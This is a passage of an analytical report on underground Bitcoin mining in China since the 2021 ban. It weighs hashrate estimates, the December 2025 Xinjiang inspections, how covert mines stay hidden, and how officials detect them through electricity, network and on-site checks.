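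Manufacturers' sales figures are another possible check. Canaan, a Chinese-founded machine maker listed on the Nasdaq exchange, breaks down its revenue by country in its annual reports. An increase in revenue from China would suggest that miners there were buying, but a Chinese company with mines in Ethiopia can order at home and ship the machines abroad. The figures can also understate purchases by miners in China, because a dealer in Hong Kong or Singapore can buy machines that are recorded as foreign sales and send them to Xinjiang.

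Estimating hashrate from revenue also requires dividing by the price per TH/s. At $15 per TH/s, for example, sales of $100 million would supply 6.7 EH/s, or about 6 per cent of what Luxor estimates is running in China. Sales on that scale would be consistent with almost any of the estimates. In February 2026, Notice No. 42 barred manufacturers from selling mining machines inside China, which made their accounts an even poorer guide. Their reported Chinese revenue should now fall whether or not machines keep arriving through dealers.

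There is thus good reason to believe that China has a large mining industry, but the figure of 115 EH/s rests on Luxor alone.

### A smaller share of a much larger network

China's share of world hashrate fell from 21.11 per cent in January 2022 to 12.2 per cent in June 2026. Over the same period the hashrate inside the country nearly tripled, from 39.6 to about 115 EH/s. The share fell because the world network grew fivefold, from about 188 to 940 EH/s.

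By Luxor's estimate, China's mining capacity in June 2026 was about 1.6 times the 70.9 EH/s of May 2021, or 1.4 times the higher baseline of 80 EH/s from the previous section. Even with the higher baseline, the estimate would have to be more than 40 per cent too high for China to have less capacity than it had in early 2021.

The ban seems to have kept Chinese mining well below the level it would otherwise have reached, though not below its level before the ban. If China had kept its May 2021 share of 44 per cent, it would have had more than 410 EH/s in June 2026, over three times Luxor's estimate. That comparison probably exaggerates the ban's effect, because China's share was already falling before the ban and might have continued to fall.

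Much of the growth also came from better machines. Reaching 70.9 EH/s takes about 709,000 machines at 100 TH/s each, a good speed in 2021, while reaching 115 EH/s takes 575,000 machines at 200 TH/s each. China may well have fewer mining machines than before the ban, although together they make far more guesses.

### From hashrate to electricity

A fleet that uses one joule per terahash draws one megawatt for each EH/s, so

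power in megawatts = hashrate in EH/s × efficiency in J/TH.

At 20 J/TH, China's 115 EH/s would draw 2.3 gigawatts excluding cooling, or about 20 billion kilowatt-hours over a year. The 2.3 gigawatts is about 1.5 times the total increase in Kazakhstan's electricity demand in 2021, when displaced Chinese miners were arriving there.

The main uncertainty is the age of the machines. Philpot says modern ones use 14 to 17 J/TH and older ones use 25 or more. If nearly every machine in China were new, with an average of 15 J/TH, the mines would need about 1.7 gigawatts. At an average of 30 J/TH, they would need about 3.5 gigawatts.

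The price of electricity helps narrow this down. Miners call their income per unit of hashrate the hashprice, and quote it per petahash per second (PH/s), a thousandth of an EH/s. In June 2026 it averaged a record low of $27.70 a day, according to CoinShares figures in Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*. Old machines that use 25 J/TH need 600 kilowatt-hours a day to supply one PH/s, so they cover their electricity bill only if power costs less than about 4.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The limit is 3.8 cents for machines at 30 J/TH and 7.7 cents for those at 15 J/TH.

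Philpot wrote in April, when mining income was similarly low, that machines at 25 J/TH or worse were losing money, and estimated that 252 EH/s of older capacity worldwide was idle. Such machines do lose money at ordinary industrial electricity prices, but a hidden mine with surplus power at two or three cents per kilowatt-hour could still run them at a profit. China's fleet could therefore be older than the world average. However, if the machines reportedly shipped to Xinjiang were new, that would suggest a newer fleet. An average of about 20 J/TH is a reasonable middle assumption.

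At 50 J/TH, the figure used earlier for the mixed fleet of 2021, China's 70.9 EH/s in May 2021 would have drawn about 3.5 gigawatts. At 2.3 gigawatts now, Chinese mines would be using about a third less power than before the ban to do 1.6 times as much computing, so the ban could look fairly successful if judged by electricity use alone. If the machines now average 30 J/TH, the top of the range, the mines would be using about as much power as before the ban.

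### The Xinjiang shutdown of December 2025

On 13 December 2025, Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan who now runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, wrote on X that mines in Xinjiang were facing new scrutiny. Two days later he said the network had lost about 100 EH/s, or 8 per cent, in a day, and estimated that at least 400,000 machines had been shut down in China. Several news outlets repeated this as evidence of a mass closure.

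Kong's two numbers imply an average of 250 TH/s per machine. Only the fastest modern machines reach that speed, and an entire region's hidden mines are unlikely to contain only those. At a more likely average of 150 to 200 TH/s, 400,000 machines would provide 60 to 80 EH/s, and a loss of 100 EH/s would take 500,000 to 670,000 machines. Kong said "at least", so his numbers do not contradict each other. The machine count could also have been calculated by dividing the network's loss by the speed of a top machine, in which case it adds no independent evidence.

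The claim is also large compared with Luxor's estimate of 145 EH/s for all of China. If 100 EH/s had gone offline in Xinjiang, that region alone would have lost about 70 per cent of the national total within a day or two.

An 8 per cent fall in hashrate in one day is weak evidence if it comes from counting blocks, because chance alone typically changes the count by about 12 per cent from one day to the next. Lopp points out in *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?* that pools can measure hashrate far more precisely because they count the partial results each miner sends in.

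TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* used this kind of data, comparing snapshots of the hashrate that each large pool reported over several days. Hashrate did fall sharply on Monday 15 December, but mostly in pools that serve North America. Foundry, the largest American pool, lost about 180 EH/s within hours, and Foundry and Luxor's pool together lost about 200 EH/s. At the time, a cold snap had led to power cuts for miners in parts of the United States.

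Pools of Chinese origin, including Antpool, F2Pool, ViaBTC, SpiderPool and Binance Pool, together lost about 100 EH/s. This matches Kong's figure, but these pools have customers in many countries. ViaBTC has many customers in Russia, and some American mines linked to the manufacturer Bitmain connect to Antpool, so the cold snap could have affected these pools too.

The two groups of pools lost about 300 EH/s at the worst point, three times the loss Kong reported for the whole network. The figures are compatible if the fall was short, because a loss of 300 EH/s for eight hours lowers the day's average by 100 EH/s.

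Most of the hashrate soon came back. By 17 December the pools' combined total was about 20 EH/s lower than before the fall. On 18 December Foundry and Luxor had more hashrate than on 14 December, and Antpool and F2Pool were down by only a few EH/s, but SpiderPool was still down by about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag suggested that an unusually large share of SpiderPool's customers may have been in Xinjiang, and estimated the lasting loss in Xinjiang at the low tens of EH/s.

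The hashrate of Litecoin, a smaller cryptocurrency mined with different machines, is further evidence of a real shutdown. It fell by about a fifth on the same Monday and had barely recovered by the time American Bitcoin mines were running normally. If the cold snap had been the only cause, Litecoin's hashrate should have recovered by then too.

#### Machines that stopped and started again

Comparing pool data from before and after the inspections would miss any miner who switched off for a few days and then resumed. According to TheEnergyMag, some operators in Xinjiang may have done this to avoid attention. The 20 EH/s is therefore an estimate of the hashrate that stayed off, and officials could have caused several times that amount to stop for a day or two.

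If mines with 60 EH/s had shut down for three days, the pools would have recorded the fall as it happened, but combined with the much larger American one. Luxor's figures for the network are 30-day averages, so they would have dipped by only 6 EH/s, or about half a per cent. By January, China's figure would have shown no trace of the shutdown. Luxor's other inputs would not have helped, because switching a machine off for a weekend does not change who bought it or what firmware it runs.

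If SpiderPool's missing customers were in Xinjiang, at least 20 EH/s had been running there, which is independent evidence of large-scale mining years after the ban. But this figure is a minimum for one region, and is equally consistent with a national total of 60 EH/s or 200 EH/s.

#### Does Luxor's January figure confirm the loss?

Luxor lowered its estimate for China from 145 EH/s in its Q4 2025 edition to 125 EH/s in its Q1 2026 edition. The 20 EH/s drop equals SpiderPool's lasting loss, so the two methods appear to agree well.

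However, Philpot attributed the fall to major shutdowns in Xinjiang, with "approximately 400,000 rigs going dark". This is Kong's number, and it does not fit Luxor's own estimate. If shutting down 400,000 machines had removed only 20 EH/s, each would have run at 50 TH/s, half the speed of a good machine in 2021. Either most of them were back online by January or fewer were shut down. Luxor had clearly read the news about Xinjiang before it published, and may have taken it into account when it revised the figure. TheEnergyMag had also published its estimate of 20 EH/s by then.

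The season may also explain some of the change. The higher estimate is for the end of September, when Sichuan's dams still have plenty of water, and the lower one is for the middle of winter. Before the ban, miners moved to Sichuan for the rainy season and to Xinjiang for the dry season. Covert miners may find it harder to move, so some probably shut down for the dry season. Luxor's figure for China rose by 20 EH/s between June and September 2025 and fell by the same amount by January, which fits a seasonal pattern. One year of data is not enough to separate the effect of the season from that of the inspections.

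An earlier rumour is harder to reconcile with Luxor's figures. In the months before October 2025, anonymous Chinese-language accounts on X claimed that officials had raided several farms in Xinjiang and seized hundreds of thousands of machines. Seizing 300,000 machines, at 150 TH/s each, would have removed 45 EH/s, yet Luxor's estimate rose over those months. TheEnergyMag found no confirmation of the raids, and the rumour was most likely false or greatly exaggerated. If it was true, Luxor's map missed the loss of about a third of China's mining industry.

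### Enforcement or falling income?

Mining became much less profitable at about the same time as the inspections. The price of bitcoin fell from about $126,000 in October 2025 to a little over $60,000 by mid-2026, and miners everywhere switched off older machines. CoinShares called this the network's first six-month decline since the Chinese ban. A fall in China's hashrate during this period could therefore be due to lower profits, the inspections or both.

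Comparing China with other countries helps to separate the effect of enforcement from that of Bitcoin's falling price. Between the Q4 2025 and Q1 2026 editions, hashrate outside China grew from about 885 to 941 EH/s, or 6 per cent, while China's fell by 14 per cent. The price drop affected miners everywhere, so something particular to China must explain the difference. If China had grown at the same rate as the rest of the world, it would have had about 154 EH/s in January instead of 125. By this comparison, enforcement accounts for at most roughly 30 EH/s, and that gap also includes the effect of the dry season and any error in Luxor's estimates.

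After January the pattern reversed. Between the Q1 and Q3 2026 editions, China's hashrate fell by 8 per cent, from 125 to 115 EH/s, while the rest of the world's fell by 12 per cent. The American decline was especially steep because several large companies were converting their mines into AI data centres, which earn more per megawatt. Even without the United States, hashrate in the other countries, where mining is mostly legal, fell by 11 per cent, slightly more than in China.

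Philpot nevertheless attributed China's decline to enforcement in Xinjiang that "continues to bleed underground capacity", although the same edition attributed the decline of the whole network to low income. The figures since January don't support the enforcement explanation. Low income alone could explain China's loss of 10 EH/s and, judging by other countries, should have caused a larger one.

Officials may still have caused part of China's 8 per cent loss by closing mines they found in continuing inspections. If hidden mines have unusually cheap power, they should have survived the fall in income better than most. Mines in Paraguay did so on cheap hydropower, and hashrate there rose from 43 to 44 EH/s. But cheap power did not protect all mines. Ethiopia also relies on a large dam, and its hashrate fell from 27.5 to 23 EH/s over the same months.

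## How do underground mines stay hidden, and how are they found?

A Bitcoin mine has to draw electricity around the clock, get rid of heat and stay connected to a mining pool. Covert miners in China keep electricity use at each site low, use power that doesn't pass through a public meter, or put their machines in buildings that already use a lot of electricity. Officials look for both the electricity use and the pool connections. Their published results mostly cover large mines that closed in 2021 and thousands of very small operations. They have published much less about the medium-sized sites that probably do most of the mining today.

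The fullest first-hand account comes from CNBC, which in December 2021 interviewed a miner it called Ben. He had 1,000 machines on grid power around the country and another 5,000 at two hydropower sites in Sichuan, of 12 and 8 megawatts. These numbers are plausible, since 5,000 good machines of that time would have drawn about 15 of the sites' combined 20 megawatts. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also names off-grid power and small, scattered sites as the main ways of hiding, but it cites the CNBC report, so it is not independent confirmation. Reporters mostly meet miners who have not been caught, and who may overestimate how safe they are.

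### How many sites would it take?

Ben told CNBC that a mine of more than one megawatt in one place now counted as sizable in China. With machines that run at 200 TH/s and use 20 J/TH, each draws 4 kilowatts, so one megawatt supplies 250 of them. That many fit into one or two shipping containers. Together they provide 50,000 TH/s, or 0.05 EH/s, and it would take 2,300 such sites to reach the 115 EH/s that Luxor estimates for China. In general,

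number of sites = hashrate in EH/s × efficiency in J/TH ÷ megawatts per site.

The table uses 20 J/TH throughout. At 15 J/TH there would be 1,725 sites, and at 30 J/TH there would be 3,450. Cooling would slightly increase the power each site needs.

| Type of site | Machines | Power | Hashrate | Sites needed for 115 EH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rural house | 4 | 16 kW | 0.0008 EH/s | about 144,000 |
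| A "sizable" mine | 250 | 1 MW | 0.05 EH/s | 2,300 |
| Ben's smaller dam | 2,000 | 8 MW | 0.4 EH/s | about 290 |
| A large covert mine | 5,000 | 20 MW | 1 EH/s | 115 |

The last row is based on Marshall Long, a veteran miner who told CNBC that his friends in China usually ran their machines in blocks of 20 megawatts or less. A little over a hundred mines at the top of that range could account for Luxor's whole estimate. Houses are unlikely to account for it, because miners would need to find well over a hundred thousand of them and keep them all supplied with machines. Most of the hidden hashrate is therefore probably at sites of a megawatt or more, even if there are far more small sites.

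### Small sites on the public grid

Ben plugged his 1,000 grid-powered machines into industrial power lines wherever friends let him use spare capacity. "You won't find a pattern," he told CNBC. Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground* (2022) describes a smaller operation run by a miner using the name Lee. In less than a month, Lee moved more than 20 machines from large mining farms to five rural locations, with only a few in any one house.

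Spreading the machines out keeps each electricity bill low and limits what a miner can lose in one raid. Lee thought it very unlikely that officials would find all of his machines. But miners who do this pay grid prices, which Ben called "really expensive", and rely on a friend or householder at every site.

In June 2026, a mine's profit depended heavily on the price of electricity. Miners earned an average of $27.70 a day per PH/s, so a one-megawatt site with 50 PH/s earned $1,385 a day. It used 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost $1,200 at five US cents each and left $185 for rent, repairs and machines. At two cents each, the electricity cost $480 and left $905.

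Small sites are also easier to detect than Lee suggested. Even one modern machine uses far more electricity than an ordinary home, and four use about 340 kilowatt-hours a day, which the electricity company can see on the meter. A miner in a village goes undetected only if nobody follows up the odd reading or the company's alarm is set for larger users.

### Small dams

A mine that takes its power straight from a dam doesn't appear on the grid company's meters. At one of his Sichuan sites, Ben had paid a one-time fee to lease an entire off-grid power plant. CNBC reported that even before the ban, miners with enough money had been renting or building their own transformers and substations to take power directly from the plant. Sichuan and neighbouring Yunnan have thousands of dams, many of them small and remote.

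The mine still leaves evidence at the dam that powers it. A power plant cannot move, and officials can find out how much electricity it can generate. If an 8-megawatt plant sells almost no electricity to the grid during the rainy season, an inspector has good reason to visit. The plant's owner and workers also know what the electricity is for, so the miner depends on their silence.

The other drawback is that small dams produce much less power outside the wet season, which runs from May to late autumn. Miners used to move to coal-fired regions for the winter, but CNBC reported that Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia were now closed to them. A miner who stays beside a small dam may have idle machines for five months of the year.

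Kevin Zhang of Foundry expected China's share of world mining to fall to 5 per cent as the dams ran low. Cambridge's figure for January 2022, in the middle of the dry season, was 21.11 per cent. Unless that figure is badly wrong, most mining in China that winter used power from sources other than dams, although dams were important to the miners CNBC interviewed.

### Factories and data centres

Miners can also put their machines where heavy electricity use is normal. One miner told The Block (*China's escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round*, 2021) that some people made deals with factories to set up medium-sized mines inside them. Lee mentioned metal processors in particular. If a plant normally draws 20 megawatts, a one-megawatt mine raises its consumption by only 5 per cent, which a busy month could also explain.

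The miner has to pay the factory for electricity and for the risk it takes, and the arrangement relies on personal trust because any employee could report it. The mine is much easier to notice when orders fall or the workers go home for a holiday, because it keeps drawing a steady megawatt while the factory is idle.

An ordinary data centre is even better cover in some respects, since it is expected to run day and night, produce heat and exchange data with distant servers. The NDRC's 2021 notice specifically prohibited mining under the name of a data centre, and Jiangsu province targeted such operations that October. An inspection of the interior would expose the mine, because mining machines are loud and look nothing like ordinary servers.

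Data centres seem to have become more important since then. Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that miners were using surplus computing capacity left by overinvestment in data centres. Ordinary servers and AI chips cannot mine Bitcoin profitably, so miners are presumably using the buildings, power connections and cooling. An operator with empty halls has a reason to rent them to miners without asking many questions.

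### Remote sites in Xinjiang

By 2025 miners were again working in Xinjiang, one of the regions CNBC had described as closed. A private miner named Wang told Reuters that he had started there in late 2024 (copy of the report on GulfBase, 2025). He said that much of Xinjiang's energy could not be sent elsewhere, so people used it for mining, and that new projects were under construction.

Xinjiang covers about a sixth of China. According to TheEnergyMag, its deserts, mountains and thin population attract miners who want to avoid notice. A remote site can be much larger than one in a village or a factory. It can also buy surplus power for less than an electricity company in eastern China would charge.

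But a remote location hides a mine only from passers-by. Whoever generates the power knows who is buying it, trucks have to deliver the machines, and a large site needs transformers and cooling equipment visible from the air. An owner who puts thousands of machines in one place can also lose them all in one inspection. Wang's remark about construction suggests that some people in Xinjiang considered this risk acceptable in 2025, shortly before the inspections that December.

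### Looking for unusual electricity use

Electricity companies can compare a customer's power use with the customer's past use or with that of similar customers. A mine stands out because it uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, on holidays and working days. The Block reported in 2021 that China's electrical utility had been getting better at finding mines this way, in homes as well as businesses.

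Some miners responded by running their machines for only part of the week. This lowers consumption, but a machine that runs half the time earns half as much and loses its resale value just as fast. It also helps only against checks on total use, because a megawatt load is conspicuous in a village even if it switches on and off.

Power monitoring can find a medium-sized mine on an ordinary grid connection. One expert told CNBC that such miners were "100% screwed" because their electrical footprint was so easy to spot. Monitoring misses mines that are off the grid and has trouble detecting those inside factories. It also produces false alarms, since cold stores, pumping stations and legitimate data centres have steady loads too, and someone has to visit the site to tell them from mines.

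The largest official results concern electricity. In a January 2022 review of the campaign, *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* (roughly, "Weaving a tight net to eliminate virtual currency mining"), the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that Inner Mongolia had closed 45 mining projects in the first nine months of 2021, which in theory would save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of about 750 megawatts, or 17 megawatts per project.

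At 50 J/TH, the efficiency assumed earlier for the 2021 fleet, 750 megawatts would support 15 EH/s. Cambridge had estimated Inner Mongolia's share of world hashrate at 8 per cent, or about 13 EH/s in May 2021. The two figures are close, which suggests that officials found most of the region's large mines. These had opened while mining was tolerated, and many would have been easy to find through their electricity contracts.

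Yunnan's results are more relevant to hidden mining. According to Science and Technology Daily, the province's energy bureau announced in December 2021 that illegal supply to Bitcoin mines from small and medium-sized dams had fallen to zero, saving an estimated 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That averages about 230 megawatts, enough for 5 to 8 EH/s at 30 to 50 J/TH. Officials could evidently identify mines beside dams by checking the dams themselves.

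The claim of zero is open to some doubt, however, because the bureau was reporting on its own success and made the announcement in the dry season, when many mines at small dams would have been short of power anyway. An inspection the following July, in the wet season, would have been a better test.

Officials also penalized miners by cutting off their electricity or raising its price. In June 2021 Sichuan told power companies to stop supplying every mine in the province within days, according to Hong Kong Free Press. The NDRC's notice in September added a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about four US cents, and allowed provinces to go higher, as Hainan did with 0.80 yuan. On the June 2026 figures above, even the national rate would cost a one-megawatt mine about $1,000 a day, more than the $905 margin of a mine that paid two cents for power. The surcharge gives miners another reason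 to leave the grid, because a miner with a private line from a dam has no utility bill to add it to. The notice therefore also forbade power producers, small dams in particular, from supplying mines directly.

### Looking for connections to pools

A miner connected to a pool exchanges small amounts of data with it all day. The network addresses of the big pools are widely known, so an internet provider can list the customers who connect to them. The three main Chinese providers are state-owned, and investigators can ask them to identify those customers.

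The Block described a photograph of part of such a list, apparently from an investigation in Shanghai in October 2021. It showed the addresses of suspected miners, the pools they connected to and the currencies they seemed to be mining. All the miners' addresses belonged to China Telecom customers. Miners elsewhere told each other in chat groups that their internet provider had phoned to ask about suspected mining and then sent staff to look.

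Ben described a longer chain, in which China Telecom reported suspicious activity to the central government, the central government told the province or town, and the local government phoned the power plant. When this happened at one of his sites, the plant's owner covered for him. Ben switched off his machines for a few days, disguised his network traffic better and started again. He told CNBC that China Telecom looked for unusual electricity use, but a telecoms company is much better placed to notice unusual traffic.

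#### How miners disguise the traffic

Encryption stops the internet provider from reading what a miner sends, but the provider can still see where it goes, so the miner also needs a relay whose address is not on any list of known pools. An official at an overseas mining company told Forkast that the pools' own developers had built private, encrypted relays and replaced them when they stopped working. With such a relay, the provider sees only a long-lasting encrypted connection to an unfamiliar server. This could have many explanations, although in China a connection that looks like a VPN may itself attract attention.

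The number of connections can also expose a mine. If each of 2,000 machines contacts the pool directly, the internet provider sees 2,000 connections from a valley with a few hundred residents. One pool helped Ben set up a server at the mine to prevent this. The server hands out work to the machines, collects their results and forwards them to the pool over a handful of connections. Ben said this made the site look like five machines from outside.

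These measures cost little compared with moving a mine or giving up cheap power. Network monitoring therefore works best against people who take no precautions, such as an employee with a mining machine under the desk. The 2021 scans found many such people.

#### The scans in Jiangsu and Zhejiang

The communications regulator in Jiangsu province announced in October 2021 that it had found 4,502 IP addresses involved in mining. It estimated that they had a combined computing power of more than 10,000 TH/s and used 260,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. According to The Block, 21 per cent of the addresses were in government agencies, public schools and enterprises. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the search took place during a power shortage, and that Jiangsu and neighbouring Zhejiang were targeting miners who used the resources of public institutions.

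The Jiangsu figures cannot be for Bitcoin mines. Efficient Bitcoin machines of the time would have needed only about 7,200 kilowatt-hours a day to supply 10,000 TH/s, roughly a thirty-sixth of the reported amount. Most of the electricity must have gone to other currencies, whose guesses take far more energy each, or to ordinary computers. The Block reported that many small operations in China were using graphics cards to mine ether, then the second-largest cryptocurrency. The Ethereum network stopped using mining in September 2022, so much of what the scan found would have disappeared without any enforcement.

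The scan found a tiny share of China's Bitcoin mining. Even if all 10,000 TH/s had been Bitcoin hashrate, it would have been 1/3,000 of Cambridge's estimate for China that September. The scan found about 11 megawatts of mining, less than the larger of Ben's two dams. Traffic from the province to mining pools was also small. Forkast reported 136.77 megabits per second, an average of 30 kilobits per second per address, which is less than an ordinary voice call can use. Because that is too little traffic to give a miner away, investigators have to recognise its destination.

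Zhejiang's investigation went further because inspectors visited some of the addresses. The province had identified 4,699 addresses in July 2021, and Forkast, citing the Communist Party's anti-corruption commission, reported that 183 of them belonged to 78 state-owned bodies. In September four teams made surprise visits to 20 of these bodies and found that 14 were mining deliberately. In all, officials concluded that 34 state bodies had mined deliberately and that somebody had infected computers at another 32 with mining software. They took 68 machines out of use and punished 48 people, 21 of whom worked for state-owned companies or Party agencies.

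Nearly half of the state bodies for which officials gave a cause were thus victims rather than miners. A guide from Guangdong University of Technology, *虚拟货币“挖矿”排查及防范方法* (roughly, "How to check for and prevent virtual currency mining"), also distinguishes active from passive mining, and calls the hidden software the main difficulty in cleaning up. An infected office computer contacts a pool just as a miner's machine does, so it adds one address to the count even though it contributes almost nothing to Bitcoin's hashrate.

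Even Zhejiang's numbers vary. According to an October announcement reported by Forkast, there were 184 addresses at 77 public bodies, and inspectors had confirmed mining at 119 addresses in 20 of them. The later account gives 36 addresses for the 20 bodies that the teams visited. The gap between the state-owned shares of addresses in Jiangsu (21 per cent) and Zhejiang (4 per cent) is also suspiciously large for two neighbouring provinces with almost the same total. They may have defined "state-owned" differently.

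#### The national counts

Qihoo 360, a Chinese antivirus company, reported detecting an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day across China in November 2021, mainly in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong. The company was promoting a monitoring system that could give officials each miner's address, location, network type and connection frequency, according to Forkast. CoinGape's *This Chinese Security Company Launched Tool to Monitor Crypto Mining* adds that the addresses were mostly on home broadband, company lines and data-centre networks.

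The count is good evidence that people, or malicious programs, were still mining some kind of cryptocurrency, and CNBC took it as a sign that underground mining was still active. But the four provinces are populous, industrial and coastal, and they lack the cheap surplus power that attracted Bitcoin miners to Sichuan and Xinjiang. The addresses are concentrated roughly where China's computers are. Qihoo 360's system probably caught few of the large Bitcoin mines, whose owners had the most reason to disguise their traffic.

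Statista's *Number of monthly active mining host IPs in China* gives 4.7 million for the end of 2021, more than forty times the daily average of 109,000. A monthly total should be higher than a daily average, because home connections often change their address and each new one is counted again. But even if all 109,000 addresses had changed every day, the monthly total would be only 3.3 million. The two counts must also differ in what they count as mining or in how much of the internet they cover. Statista warns that an address is not a miner, that operators spread their traffic over many addresses, and that about a fifth of the addresses are outside China.

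### Inspections and tip-offs

An on-site inspection can confirm or rule out mining that other methods only suggest. Inspectors can tell a mine from a cold-storage warehouse, and a deliberate miner from the owner of an infected computer. During the closures of June 2021, a former miner in Sichuan told reporters that working groups had come to make sure the machines had been removed as well as switched off, according to Hong Kong Free Press. Removal matters because a miner can restart an idle machine in minutes.

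Inspections are slow, though, and cover few places. Zhejiang sent its four teams to 20 sites, and a province would need far more staff to visit thousands. Inspections also fail when miners are warned. In Ben's case, the local government phoned the plant, which gave him time to switch off. Officials in Shanghai asked data-centre operators to inspect themselves, which takes officials little work but mainly catches customers who were mining without the operator's knowledge.

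Reports from the public can lead inspectors to mines that have no meter and no suspicious traffic. Forkast's *Illegal crypto mining in Inner Mongolia’s crosshairs as reporting hotline set up* describes the telephone hotline, email address and office that Inner Mongolia set up to receive them. Neighbours may report a mine because they hear the fans, and a former employee or a rival may report one out of a grudge. Reports are less likely if the mine is in the desert, where it has no neighbours, or in a village where several families earn rent from the machines.

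One tip led to the largest seizure of that period with an official count. In September 2021, officials in Bayannur, Inner Mongolia, found 10,100 machines in the warehouse of a business park that, as Forkast noted, the government operated. If each machine ran at 100 TH/s, together they would have provided about 1 EH/s, or 3 per cent of Cambridge's figure for China that month.

Most of the 10,100 seized machines were probably not running. The official statement quoted by AMBCrypto describes equipment piled up in a warehouse and an on-site power consumption of 1,104 kilowatt-hours. At about 3 kilowatts each, the machines would have used that much in little more than two minutes if all of them had been on. If the intended figure was 1,104 kilowatts, that could have run fewer than 400 machines. The seizure may have prevented a large mine from starting, or stopped a shipment abroad, but it removed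 little hashrate at the time.

Inner Mongolia also tried to search for hidden mines continuously. It hired a local company to help build a unit for this, on a government budget of $46,000, according to The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia hires contractor to search for illegal crypto mining*. That would buy 38 days of electricity for a one-megawatt mine at five cents per kilowatt-hour. It could pay for some data analysis, but hardly for regular site visits across a region more than twice the size of France.

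### Following the machines and the money

Mining machines are specialised, bulky and made by only a few companies, so in principle officials could track them from the factory to the mine. This would work even if the mine used off-grid power and disguised its network traffic. Science and Technology Daily's account of the campaign mentions no agency tracking machines this way. It describes market regulators checking company registrations, the power sector monitoring electricity use, telecoms authorities examining network traffic, banks looking for unusual payments and internet regulators dealing with exchanges.

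Tracing would also have been hard in 2021, because China already had a huge number of mining machines and many were being moved. Mark Zhou, head of the repair company Meta-Luban, told Forkast in 2022 that his workshops in Sichuan and Shenzhen handled about 20,000 machines a month. He said around 80 per cent of his clients were from China, but most of the equipment was going abroad. An anonymous source at a repair company told Forkast the same year that most of its clients were still in China. This does not prove that the machines were mining there, because a Chinese client may well own a mine in Kazakhstan or Texas.

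A repair shop knows where it returns each machine, so its records could be very useful to an investigator. A manufacturer's records could be too, if they included serial numbers and delivery addresses. Neither would show where a machine went if its buyer later resold it for cash, and machines from before the ban would be missing.

Payments are also hard to trace. Pools pay in bitcoin, so a Chinese bank has no record of the income until the miner sells the coins for yuan through someone with an account there. Many miners never need to sell for yuan. Zhang told CNBC that miners valued their machines partly because they gave access to money outside China's strict capital controls. A police official quoted by Science and Technology Daily said that officers had solved 259 cases of money laundering through virtual currency in 2021 and seized coins worth more than 11 billion yuan, but these figures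 do not show how much of the money, if any, came from mines.

### Raids and prosecutions since 2022

Official figures become much scarcer after the first year. By May 2022 Inner Mongolia had closed 49 mines, only four of them since the previous September, according to Forkast. The rate had dropped from five a month to about one every two months. Forkast suggested that the campaign either had succeeded or was losing momentum. The slowdown could also have occurred because the remaining miners were hiding better.

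In March 2022 the Party's anti-corruption commission complained that employees of state bodies kept mining with public resources despite the ban, Forkast reported. It based this renewed warning on the Zhejiang investigation of the previous autumn, not on new raids. In Xinjiang in 2025, unconfirmed rumours of mass seizures were followed by inspections in December. The scale of those inspections is known only from an industry executive's posts and mining pool data.

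Prosecutions are an even poorer guide, because court records are likely to miss many of the mines that officials found. The ban did not make mining a crime, so a prosecutor needs some other offence, such as stealing electricity, breaking into computers or, for an official who protected a mine, abuse of power. A miner who pays for his electricity and uses his own machines may face only closure and a higher bill.

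### Why the counts do not add up to a total

These numbers cannot be scaled up to the whole country without knowing what fraction of the mines each search would find. An address may represent one infected laptop or, if it belongs to a server like Ben's, thousands of machines. If each of Qihoo 360's 109,000 addresses had represented one Bitcoin machine running at 100 TH/s, they would have provided 10.9 EH/s, about a quarter of Cambridge's estimate for January 2022. The true figure could be close to zero or several times higher than 10.9 EH/s.

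Seizure counts are also hard to interpret, because a rise may reflect more mining, more inspectors or one lucky tip. Science and Technology Daily reported that China had essentially eliminated its large mines by the end of 2021, yet Cambridge's data imply that the country still had 39.6 EH/s of hashrate in January 2022, which would have needed between 1.2 and 2 gigawatts. Both could be true if the remaining mines were small enough, for example 1,200 to 2,000 mines of one megawatt each.

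Officials could estimate the total number of mines in a province by comparing two separate searches. Suppose a search of electricity records finds 100 mines, a search of network traffic finds 80, and 20 appear in both. The traffic search found 20 of the 100 mines in the electricity records, or a fifth. If it also found a fifth of all the mines in the province, the total would be 400.

This calculation assumes that a mine missed by the first search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. In China that assumption would fail, because a careful miner with an off-grid dam is also likely to use a private relay and so would appear on neither list. The estimate of 400 would then be too low by an unknown amount. Surprise visits to randomly chosen dams, factories and data centres would avoid this bias. Zhejiang's inspections in September 2021 came closest, but the teams chose from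 state bodies that a traffic scan had already flagged.

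## Why do local authorities and companies tolerate some mining?

Whoever sells electricity to a covert mine knows it is there, the landlord usually does too, and in a small county the local government may well have heard about it. Each can gain from keeping quiet, but the ministries in Beijing that want the mine closed depend largely on them to report it.

This conflict of interest probably explains much of the mining that survives, though there is little direct evidence that officials have protected mines since 2021. The best-documented case is that of Xiao Yi, a former city Party chief, but he supported mining before the ban.

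### Power that nobody else will buy

Wind and solar farms in western China can often produce more electricity than the lines to the eastern cities can carry. When this happens, the farms have to cut their output (curtailment) and earn nothing for the power they could have supplied. In 2024 the government raised the share of output that energy-rich regions may curtail from 5 to 10 per cent, according to Energy Connects' *China’s Wasting Too Much Renewable Power as Curtailments Rise* (2026).

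Some regions are well past the new limit. Power Technology (2025) reported that in the first half of 2025 Tibet curtailed 30.2 per cent of its wind power and 33.9 per cent of its solar power, and Qinghai curtailed 15.2 per cent of its solar power. The Japan Times (2025) put Xinjiang's curtailment rate above 10 per cent. Xinjiang's rate since then is hard to follow because the National Energy Administration stopped publishing monthly provincial figures in March 2026.

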